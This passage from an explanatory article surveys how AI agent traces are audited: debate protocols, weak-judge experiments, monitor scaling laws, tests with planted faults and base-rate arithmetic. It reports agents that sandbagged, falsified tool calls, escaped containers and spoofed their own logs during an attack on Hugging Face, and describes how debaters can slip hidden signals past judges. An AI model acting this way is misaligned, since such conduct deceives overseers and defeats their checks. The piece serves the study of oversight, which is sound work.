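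Suppose one of 16 subclaims is false and neither model knows which. The rival gives each a 1/16 chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the audited model picks is probably true, so the rival's estimate is off by only 1/16. If the audited model hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to 1/256. The audited model therefore gains almost nothing by obfuscating. The proof shows that for any strategy the audited model uses, there is a rival that keeps the average gain from such tricks small and needs only a limited multiple of the audited model's computing power.

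But a dishonest rival can use the same vagueness against a sound argument. Suppose a proof has 40 steps, all of which must be correct and are. The rival's estimates assume that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the one. The estimate for each step is off by only 2.5 percentage points, but together the estimates imply that the proof certainly fails.

To exclude such cases, the guarantee for honest arguments requires *stability*. Suppose each answer to a subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, and the errors may be related in any way. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every such ε,

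P(the overall answer is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε

For the 40-step proof, ρ is 40. An argument that combines a lot of evidence does better. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If a random quarter are wrong, each favourable study is wrong with probability 1/4 and the majority is certain to fail, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

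A useful training signal takes roughly ρ^d debates, where d is the number of rounds. If the rival picks subclaims at random, it takes q^d, where q is the number of subclaims per round. With 16 subclaims per round, five rounds and a ρ of 4, that is about 1,000 debates, compared with about a million for random picking. For the 40-step proof, ρ equals q, so the two numbers are the same. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean proofs for mathematical parts like this and debate for the less exact ones.

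The theory allows the rival a lot of computing power. The upper bound includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims, and for 16 subclaims that factor is about 280 trillion. A trained model might do well with far less, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. The first version of the main theorem also mistakenly defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. The corrected version of July 2026 uses the probability of each subclaim on its own, as above.

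Stability matters only for accepting sound arguments. An audited model with only an unstable argument will tend to lose even when its answer is right, so an auditor should read a loss as "not shown" rather than "false". A win in a single debate does not certify the verdict on a particular 4-million-token trace either, because the guarantee concerns average payoffs over many questions. The guarantee does give developers reason to expect training on these debates to reward correct answers, provided the training finds strategies close to the best ones.

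Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the result from *Prover-Estimator Debate* in a post. In a comment on it, Barnes, who had helped discover obfuscated arguments, was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether such arguments are a problem for methods that keep breaking questions into smaller ones. A later theory paper, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), proposes a protocol that it describes as instance-optimal, meaning that the protocol does about as well as possible on each individual problem and not just in the worst case.

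### What else a winning argument can convey

All these protocols reward a debater for winning, but there may be many honest ways to win. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines how a debater can use that freedom. In its example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. It is, and a debater can prove it by choosing accurate evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict but may also come to believe that maintenance was neglected, which nobody in the debate had to defend.

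In the 2023 protocol for judgements that vary, the audited model reports a probability at each step and the rival objects only to clear errors. The audited model can send one of two signals by slightly raising or slightly lowering every report. If each shift is small enough, its chance of winning stays within about one percentage point of the chance that the computation it is defending outputs "yes".

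With a shift of Δ per step, the information conveyed over T steps grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until it reaches a constant fraction of everything there is to reveal. With K = 1, the proof allows shifts of up to about 1/2,400. At that size, Δ²T reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps, so a debate could convey a lot in this way, but only if it were very long.

Holland and colleagues' result is about an abstract protocol, and they don't report that language models do this. But it does show that correct verdicts alone don't discourage this behavior. A debater trained only to win could still choose a winning strategy that also serves another aim.

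Their partial remedy lets the rival object to a steady drift as well as to a single error. The auditor averages the differences between the reported and true probabilities over a window of W steps, so it can detect shifts smaller by a factor of √W. With a window of 100 steps, it can detect shifts ten times smaller, but it has to check 100 steps instead of one. The remedy also works only against persistent shifts in the reported numbers. In the bridge debate, every piece of evidence could be accurate, and the rival would have no drift to point to.

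## Experiments with judges who lack the text, the ability or both

The proofs about debate assume debaters who play perfectly and a judge who can check any single step. Real debaters and judges fall short of this, and experiments since 2022 give some idea of how far. Some experiments hid the text from the judge, while others showed the judge everything but used one less capable than the debaters. Outside help has made up for missing text much more reliably than for missing ability. The auditor in the running example reads only 25,000 of 4 million tokens at a time, and it may also be a worse programmer than the model it checks.

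### Judges who had not read the story

Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mainly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. General knowledge helps little because the stories are fiction. The researchers kept the right answer and one tempting wrong answer, had someone argue for each, and asked a judge to choose between them, so a random guess was right half the time.

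Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, let people open the story but gave them only 90 seconds with it. In about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, short passages picked out by the argument writers raised judges' accuracy from 68.0% with the story alone to 73.3%, but adding the arguments brought no further improvement (71.7%).

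One possible reason was that neither side had answered the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same group, added counter-arguments and allowed five minutes per judgement. Judges who had the story and the quoted passages were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% of the time with arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

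Debate did better when the judge had no access to the story. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited mostly university debaters. Their judges saw only the arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, other judges took part in *consultancy*, where they questioned a single adviser who had read the story and argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

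*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters, and both people and models as judges. The table gives the share of correct verdicts in the two studies, with the 2023 results in the first two rows and the 2024 results in the last two.

| Debaters or adviser | Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate | Full text |
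|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
| GPT-4 | People | Not measured | 80% | 78% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (earlier study) |

Khan and colleagues chose judges who were about as capable as the debaters but couldn't see the text. Debate closed about three fifths of the accuracy gap between knowing nothing of the story and reading all of it when the judge was a language model, and nearly all of the gap when the judges were people. These debates were at most 900 words long. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, the judges saw only 3.5% of the story on average.

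The errors show how much the judge depended on the debaters. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after human consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In a debate, an opponent can supply that evidence if they find it, but in 46% of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the honest debater had left out important evidence. GPT-4 was a poor debater at the time and often repeated quotations it had already used, which may be why it did no better in debate than as an adviser.

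Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate when single advisers were. They increased persuasiveness by, for example, having debaters and advisers write up to 16 drafts and use the most convincing one.

Part of debate's advantage comes from hearing both sides. The 2024 paper *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* includes a comparison in which two advisers defend opposite answers without responding to each other. Judges were right on 73.5% of easy questions with one adviser, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with a debate. On hard questions the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%, so the debaters' responses to each other may matter more there.

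### When nothing is hidden from the judge

These judges could have answered most of the questions by reading the story, but having a whole proof doesn't help an auditor that can't follow it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on gaps in ability in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

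Judges who could not see the article did better with debate than alone, but they did not outperform judges who had the article. When nothing was hidden, judges weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing from debate compared with answering alone.

A likely explanation is that a genuine quotation gives an uninformed judge new evidence, which the judge can trust without trusting the debater. If the judge already has all the evidence, a debater can add only reasoning, and assessing that reasoning takes some of the ability the judge lacks. The 2022 results fit this explanation, since quoted passages helped hurried readers and arguments didn't. But Kenton and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that developers train models to answer questions directly and seldom to judge debates. Better-trained judges might therefore have gained more.

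A later study, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), did find gains from debate when nothing was hidden from the judge. It used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A strong model wrote a solution and argued for it, a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the judge heard only from the model that wrote the solution.

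The score was macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. The last column shows how often, in a sample of its correct verdicts, the judge did some checking of its own.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Solved alone (strong model, judge) | Gain from the critic, in points | Judge did its own checking (without critic, with critic) |
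|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

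Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight by itself, but it judged solutions much better with a critic than without one. Finding the rule is harder than confirming that a proposed rule contradicts one of the examples, so a critic that names the contradiction can make up for some of the ability the judge lacks. Most of the improvement in the three successful pairs came from accepting fewer wrong solutions.

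Elasky and colleagues propose that for a pair to gain, the critic has to be better at spotting errors than the judge is alone, and the judge has to check what the critic says. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's objection. The size of the gap between strong model and judge doesn't explain the results, because the larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair had similar gaps on programming problems, but only the Qwen pair gained.

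Neither condition held in either unsuccessful pair, so the experiment can't show which matters more. More capable models might also be better at both tasks. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, so the exact sizes of the gains aren't reliable. But a developer can measure both conditions before relying on a critic. In the successful pairs, the judges ended up within three points of the critic's score, so if a critic misses most faults, the auditor probably will too.

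Replies after the first critique didn't change the scores. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a different result for very weak judges, in an experiment that used a judge's verdicts as the reward for training another model. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning in writing and limited it to fewer than 50 words, a critique helped it stay accurate during training, and a reply to the critique helped further. The reply did not help a normal judge. When both had a critique, the weakened judge was still much less robust than the normal one.

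### Relying on a single adviser

The audited model often explains its own work, and accepting that explanation takes much less work than finding a competing one. Experiments with an adviser who argues for a wrong answer half the time may make accepting it look worse than it is, because a real model usually gives the answer it thinks is right. In Bowman, Hyun and colleagues' *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did better than the assistant alone or people without it.

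Kenton and colleagues therefore also let the adviser choose which answer to defend. The judge was equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen correctly or not, so its approval gave no information about whether the answer was right. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and the judge accepts 85% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. The accepted answers are still right only 90% of the time. When the adviser faced an opponent, the judge accepted somewhat fewer of the right choices but rejected many more of the wrong ones.

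A single adviser can also make a judge less accurate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people assessed claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between AI systems, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after hearing from one AI adviser. Among people who started with mainstream beliefs, the single adviser lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. It also tended to make people more confident, whether or not they were right.

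*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that language models persuaded people who were unsure of an answer equally well for true and false claims. Arguments for false claims were relatively less persuasive only when the person was already confident of the truth. If language models behave similarly, an auditor that has read none of the trace would be the most easily misled by the audited model's explanation.

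### A few fact checks can make things worse

One precaution is to let the judge check some of what it is told. In a small experiment on this, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a page describing each of three fictional worlds, and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, read the description and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge, which did not see the description, was either the same model or a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

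The judge could put a limited number of statements to another copy of the 70B model, which had the description and answered each with "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows the share of debates that the dishonest debater won.

| Checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

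Both judges did worse with one, two or five checks than with none. Two kinds of mistake explain most of the verdicts that were right without checks and wrong with them.

About 60% of the 70B judge's new errors began with a misleading reply about a statement by the honest debater. In one case, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron without dispute. The text reported the payment and didn't mention a dispute, but the reply was "no". The judge then distrusted the honest debater for a statement that was essentially true.

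In about 80% of the 8B judge's new errors, the judge asked the fact-checking model about something true but irrelevant that the dishonest debater had said, got a "yes", and took this as support for the whole argument. A better fact-checking model wouldn't prevent these errors, because the replies were correct and the judge had asked the wrong question.

The sample is small. Each percentage for five or fewer checks comes from 318 debates, three per question, so the 70B judge's 1.9% represents six debates. The difference between the 8B judge's results with no checks and with one could easily be due to chance. The 20-check result comes from only 39 debates. Although none of them produced an error, the true error rate could still be nearly 8%, so the result doesn't show whether 20 checks are better than none. The 70B judge was also right 98% of the time without any checks, which left little room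 for improvement and suggests that the false arguments were easy to recognise.

An auditor could still plausibly make these mistakes. If it asks whether the user approved an email and gets "no", it doesn't know whether the user refused or never mentioned the email. Returning the original passage with some surrounding text would let the auditor see the difference, but wouldn't stop it from checking something irrelevant.

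### When more of the trace misleads

Even genuine text from the trace can mislead a judge if the audited model wrote it to explain itself. *No One Monitor Fits All* compared five ways of monitoring agents, including interrogation and debate, with five models as monitors. *Blind debate*, in which the judge sees the debaters' arguments but not the trace, had the best average results across the models. On tasks where agents could earn a reward by cheating, the agents' reasoning sometimes misled judges who saw it.

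The best method varied widely between monitors. GPT-5 did well just by reading the trace. Blind debate raised GPT-4o's AUC by 0.31. AUC is the chance that a monitor rates a random bad trace as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The weaker GPT-4o-mini improved less with every method. Blind debate is attractive for long traces because the judge doesn't have to read them, but another model still does, and the gains were smallest for the monitors that needed the most help.

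Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, measured the effect of reasoning on its own. A model answered short factual questions, and a judge said whether it was certain that the answer was correct, once after seeing only the answer and once after also seeing the reasoning. If an "uncertain" counts as a flag, their results give these catch and false alarm rates:

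| Model answering | Judge | Catch rate: answer only | Catch rate: with reasoning | False alarm rate: answer only | False alarm rate: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50% | 14% | 16% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 92% | 9% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 83% | 13% | 6% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 37% | 8% | 22% |

The weak model's reasoning persuaded the weak judge to accept most of the model's wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found errors in the same reasoning, but it also rejected many correct answers. DeepSeek-V3.1's more polished reasoning misled both stronger judges. GPT-4o's informedness, the catch rate minus the false alarm rate, fell from 0.77 to 0.09, so it could barely tell right answers from wrong ones after reading the reasoning.

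Judges also reacted to style. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as the number of bones in an adult skeleton, without changing the answers. The share of answers GPT-4o accepted fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the statements came at the beginning, and to 39.2% when they came at the end.

Two features of this experiment probably exaggerate the danger. The judges had to answer immediately, without working anything out in writing. And when a model recalls a fact, its reasoning contains little that a judge can check, whereas an agent's trace includes commands and their results. Mathematical reasoning can be checked step by step, but on a set of math problems with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, five of six judges still became less accurate after reading the reasoning, although the change was small for two of them.

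A cautious auditor could judge the agent's actions and results before reading its explanation, so that the explanation could not sway the auditor's initial judgment.

### What happens as the ability gap grows

If help depends on the judge's ability, it should become less effective as the audited model pulls ahead. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how fast this happens in four games between an overseer and a stronger opponent. They rated models on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the opponent is rated D points above the overseer at a particular game, the overseer's chance of winning is

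1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

At D = 400, this is 1/11, or about 9%. The researchers measured general ability using ratings from a website where people compare models' answers. They then fitted lines showing how skill in each role of each game rises with general ability. The slopes of these lines determine how much a gap in general ability matters in each game.

They applied the lines to *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages that each have an 80% chance will all succeed only 51% of the time. Adding stages therefore helps only if each one becomes much easier. The estimates below assume a gap of 400 points in general ability and use the number of stages that works best.

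| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find sabotage hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate looks best only because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Its informedness would be about 0.03. The slopes are more encouraging, since better judges did better, while stronger debaters gained no overall advantage over the judge because both sides improved equally. This result depends on the debaters opposing each other, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

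The game about sabotaged code is closest to an audit. Stronger attackers did better there, mostly because their sabotage more often worked as intended. Working sabotage from a stronger model was no harder to detect than working sabotage from a weaker one. In the games, even the strongest attackers hardly exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers, so the 10% figure comes from the fitted lines, not from a direct test. The models were also playing assigned roles, and the programs were much shorter than an agent's trace. The estimates are therefore more reliable as evidence that different kinds of checking get harder at different rates than as measurements of those rates.

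### From 7,000 tokens to 4 million

The trace in the running example is about 570 times as long as the stories that Khan and colleagues used. Whether that matters to the auditor depends on how the amount of evidence needed grows with the length of the text. If a debate always had to quote 3.5% of the text, the auditor would have to read 140,000 tokens, nearly three times its reliable reading length. But many claims need a fixed amount of evidence, such as the two steps that reveal the leaked spreadsheet. Even the 40 choices behind the slanted analysis take up 20,000 tokens at 500 tokens each, though the auditor may need more of the surrounding text to understand them.

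The debaters face the greater difficulty. In the story experiments, they could read an entire story at once, and human debaters still missed important evidence. With a trace of 4 million tokens, a rival debater has to search in pieces and loses information by doing so. The story experiments measured how well a judge does when the debaters have read everything, so for a long trace their results are closer to an upper limit on what a judge could achieve with debaters of similar skill.

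Audits also differ from most of these experiments in that the judge chose between a right and a wrong answer, each equally likely to be correct, and one debater always defended the right one. If only a small share of traces are bad, an auditor as accurate as these judges would flag more good traces than bad ones. A critic that is free to agree, as in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, suits such audits better than one that must object to every trace.

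The researchers could count errors only because they knew the answers. Khan and colleagues used questions on which every careful reader had agreed, and the programming problems came with tests. A claim such as "the agent did not slant its research" has no answer key, and careful readers might disagree about it even after reading the whole trace.

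## Testing an auditor and reporting what its verdict supports

In a real audit, nobody knows beforehand what faults the traces contain, so the auditor's error rates have to be measured separately, on traces whose faults the testers already know. One recent investigation had to proceed without such error rates. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI gave three outside researchers about 1,300 traces, many of them millions of tokens long. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the researchers worked on site for six days and spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis, mostly by copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

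These copies made mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of traces. A sweep for falsified tool calls found 96 traces with clear evidence, but the researchers also found several cases it had missed, so the true number is higher. A test with planted faults could have estimated the sweep's catch rate, and from that the true number.

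### Planting faults in full-length traces

The test traces should be as long as the real ones, because good results on short traces often don't carry over to long ones. The developer plants faults at the start, middle and end of the trace. If the auditor reads the trace in pieces, a fault's position within a piece also matters, and some faults should span two pieces.

An average over positions can hide a weak spot. If an auditor catches 98% of faults at the start, 60% in the middle and 97% at the end, its average is 85%. Martin and Roger point out that a misaligned agent could wait until late in a long session to attack. An agent that knew this auditor's weak spot could attack in the middle instead, so 60% is the figure to report for deliberate misconduct.

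Martin and Roger tested only attacks confined to a short part of the trace, and they expect that attacks spread across the whole trace could be harder to catch. So the developer also needs to test the auditor on faults it can find only by connecting several parts of the trace. The developer pairs each faulty trace with a clean copy that is identical except for the fault. Without the clean copies, an auditor that had merely become more suspicious, like those in *Paranoid Monitors*, would appear to do well.

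| Planted fault | Clean twin | Likely reason for a miss |
|---|---|---|
| A command copies customer records to an outside server | The command copies them to the user's own backup | Poor reading or lack of ability |
| The same command in a passage of 2,000 tokens | As above | Lack of ability |
| The user's warning is in piece 12 and the email in piece 140 | The warning concerns a different file | The auditor lost the warning between readings |
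| An agent with a preferred conclusion makes 40 analytical choices | An agent without one does the same analysis | The auditor can't combine many small signs |

Pasting a command into a finished trace is easy, but the agent's later steps don't reflect it. Martin and Roger suspect that training on pasted attacks mainly taught their auditor to notice out-of-place commands. A more natural method is to tell an agent to misbehave and then delete the instruction from the trace.

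This is how researchers have typically produced cases of sandbagging, where an agent hides what it can do. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested current models as auditors on a METR collection that includes such cases. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best auditors caught about 80% of the sandbagging and nearly all the attempts to cheat on a task.

The supposedly clean traces need checking too. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* warns that researchers often decide whether an agent misbehaved by rules of thumb that mislabel some cases. If 1% of the "clean" traces contain a real fault and the auditor flags them all, an actual false alarm rate of 2% will be measured as about 3%. Someone should check every flagged trace in the clean set before counting it as a false alarm.

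The developer should count false alarms per trace, not per piece, and needs many clean traces to measure a low rate. If the auditor flags 2 of 100 clean traces, the true false-alarm rate could be from 0.2% to 7%. If it flags 20 of 1,000, the range narrows to between 1.2% and 3.1%. If it catches 90 of 100 planted faults, the true catch rate could be from 83% to 94%.

An auditor needs a new test whenever the auditor or the model it audits changes. When Hall and Thompson gave Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 the prompt from METR's original study, both refused to assess the traces. A developer who upgraded to one of them without testing it might mistake the lack of flags for clean results.

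A new audited model can also fail in new ways. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used those failures to build new tests.

### What planted faults leave out

Planted faults test an auditor only on the kinds of fault that somebody thought of. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats fixed tests as a way to measure known risks, and supplements them with monitoring and with auditing in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

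The unknown faults may also be harder to find than the planted ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes this argument about AI systems that do safety research, and much of it applies to other work. According to the abstract on UK AISI's website, training pressure concentrates an agent's mistakes among those reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents also make errors unlike human ones and may offer arguments that people can't evaluate, and models that share training data or weights tend to make related errors. Planted faults that people invent will resemble human mistakes, and a model related to the auditor may leave out faults that both overlook if it invents them instead.

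SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI has acknowledged it can't yet measure with confidence how many real cases its monitor misses in open-ended use. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists three kinds of check: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, where people deliberately try to get past the monitors.

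Another check is to compare the monitor's flags with problems that people noticed independently. In the discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a commenter notes that OpenAI's monitor had flagged everything employees reported, but calls this "a pretty low bar" because it involves no attack designed to evade detection. Someone replied that a model would first have to think of such an attack, and that the monitor should be able to see this in the model's written reasoning. This argument becomes weaker as models get better at working without written reasoning.

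Suppose employees reported 30 incidents and the monitor had flagged them all. By the rule of thumb used earlier for false alarms, its catch rate is probably above 90%, but only for incidents that employees notice. The monitor may miss the same incidents that employees miss.

Records from outside the trace are more useful for finding gaps. METR picked 100 random messages the agents had exchanged and searched the traces for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the traces included a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses people's responses to a model to find failures nobody had anticipated. For an agent, such signals might include users undoing its changes.

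Some work can't be checked against a known answer, even after the fact. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) studied problems that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and warns that its results may not extend to open-ended research. *Obstacles to the scalable oversight of auto-alignment research* expects that even the best human checkers won't be able to tell whether a model did such work as well as it could. It also expects thorough checking to become too expensive, and notes that models could tailor their answers to their judges.

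*Obstacles* partly gets around the lack of an answer key by using Geoguessr, a game in which players guess where a photograph was taken. Guessing takes judgement, but each photograph has a known location. A developer could test an auditor on similar tasks, but would then have to assume that its performance carries over to judgements nobody can score. There is reason to be cautious about that assumption, because debate showed promise on standard benchmarks but failed on tasks with judgement calls like those in safety research.

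The slanted analysis in the table has the same weakness. The testers know which agent had a preferred conclusion because they gave it one. An agent that developed a preference by itself might express it more subtly. Even if every finding in the audit is correct, someone can still combine them into an overconfident conclusion. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* treats this as a separate kind of failure.

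### Why most flags are wrong when bad traces are rare

Suppose a developer audits 100,000 traces, of which one in 1,000 is bad. The auditor catches 90% of bad traces and flags 2% of clean ones. It therefore flags 90 of the 100 bad traces and 1,998 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 2,088 flagged traces, or about 4%, are bad.

This share depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the developer had measured the 2% rate on only 100 clean traces, the true share could be from about 1% to 27%.

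A flag multiplies the odds that a trace is bad by 90%/2%, or 45, which raises them from 1:999 to about 1:22. For half of the flags that a second review confirms to be right, that review has to multiply the odds by another 22. If it confirms 95% of the bad traces that reach it, it can wrongly confirm at most 4.3% of the clean ones. For nine in ten to be right, that limit falls to about 0.5%. In both cases, the two stages together catch 85.5% of bad traces, because the second review can't recover any that the first one missed.

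The developer has to measure the second reviewer on clean traces that the first auditor wrongly flagged. These traces probably look more like bad ones than the average clean trace does. A second reviewer that misreads the same things as the first will confirm many of those false flags, however well it does on ordinary traces.

At the list prices given earlier, reading all 100,000 traces with Claude Haiku 5.5 could cost as little as $40,000, and rereading the flagged ones in full with Claude Fable 5.2 would add about $67,000. Using Fable for everything would cost $3.2 million. People couldn't reread even the 2,088 flagged traces, which would take more than 400,000 hours at 200 hours each. Reading only a 5,000-token passage that the auditor cites from each would take them about 520 hours, but the auditor must then cite the right passage. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks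 from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no known literature on how to extend human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

Of the 97,912 traces the auditor doesn't flag, 10 are bad. A developer could truthfully report that 99.99% of the traces that passed are good, but an auditor that never flagged anything would reach 99.9%.

An auditor's flags are much more likely to be right if a quick search first selects the traces most likely to be bad. OpenAI chose most of the traces for METR's team by searching for the name of the agents' message board, and about 7% of the resulting collection contained falsified tool calls. At that rate, the flags from the auditor in this example would be right 77% of the time.

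Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not yet suitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The estimate has to correct for the auditor's errors:

share of bad traces = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

If the auditor flags 10.8% of traces, about 10% are bad. The formula is much less useful for rare faults. If one trace in 1,000 is bad, the auditor flags 2.09% of traces. If the developer had measured the auditor's false alarm rate as 2.1% instead of 2%, the formula would give a negative share of bad traces.

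### One audit from start to finish

In the running example, the developer writes down five claims before the auditor starts reading. The auditor reads each of the 160 pieces separately, with 2,000 tokens of instructions each time, for a total of 4.32 million tokens. In this pass it looks for disguised versions of forbidden commands and lists every file that the user declared confidential. A stronger model rereads the pieces the auditor flags. The expected misses below come from a hypothetical test of the whole procedure on planted faults.

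| Claim | Method | Tokens the models read | Expected misses per 100 bad traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ran no command on the forbidden list | A program compares the log with the list, and the auditor looks for disguised versions | 4.32 million, plus about 40,000 for rereading | 10 |
| It made at most 500 paid requests | A program counts them in the log, and the developer compares the total with the provider's invoice | None | None, if the invoice is right |
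| It sent out no file after learning it was confidential | A program matches the list of confidential files with the files sent, and the auditor reads 30 outgoing messages for pasted contents | 300,000 | 19 |
| Its report mentions every statistical test it ran | A program lists the tests in the log, and the auditor compares them with the report | 20,000 | 5 |
| It did not slant its research | The auditor lists the analytical choices in a second pass, and a statistician examines them | 4.32 million | Unknown |

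The models read about 9 million tokens in total, a little more than twice the length of the trace. The statistician reads 10,000 tokens around each of 40 choices, which takes about 20 hours.

The methods that rely on a program assume that the log is accurate. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents broke out of their containers (the closed environments they ran in) and replaced part of the system that carried out their tool calls. They could then make a trace show one command while another ran. METR's team found only small, obvious tests of this technique but couldn't rule out subtler uses. An auditor can check the paid requests against the invoice, which doesn't depend on the log, but has to rely on the log for the list of statistical tests.

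The auditor's error rates matter only when it finds nothing, because a person can confirm a reported breach by reading the relevant passages. If one trace in 1,000 contains a disguised forbidden command, a clean result on the first claim lowers the chance for this trace to about one in 9,800. The one in 1,000 is an assumption, so the developer should report the catch rate and let readers apply their own estimate of how common such commands are.

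### A statement of findings

METR's report is a useful example of how to write up the result. METR states how many traces there were and how they were selected, notes that OpenAI chose the dates under investigation, and attributes to OpenAI the assurance that the traces were unredacted. METR also acknowledges that its methods would not necessarily have exposed deception by the copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack.

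OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes similar documentation for training runs. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk, but OpenAI says it is still working towards that standard.

For the running example, the statement might read:

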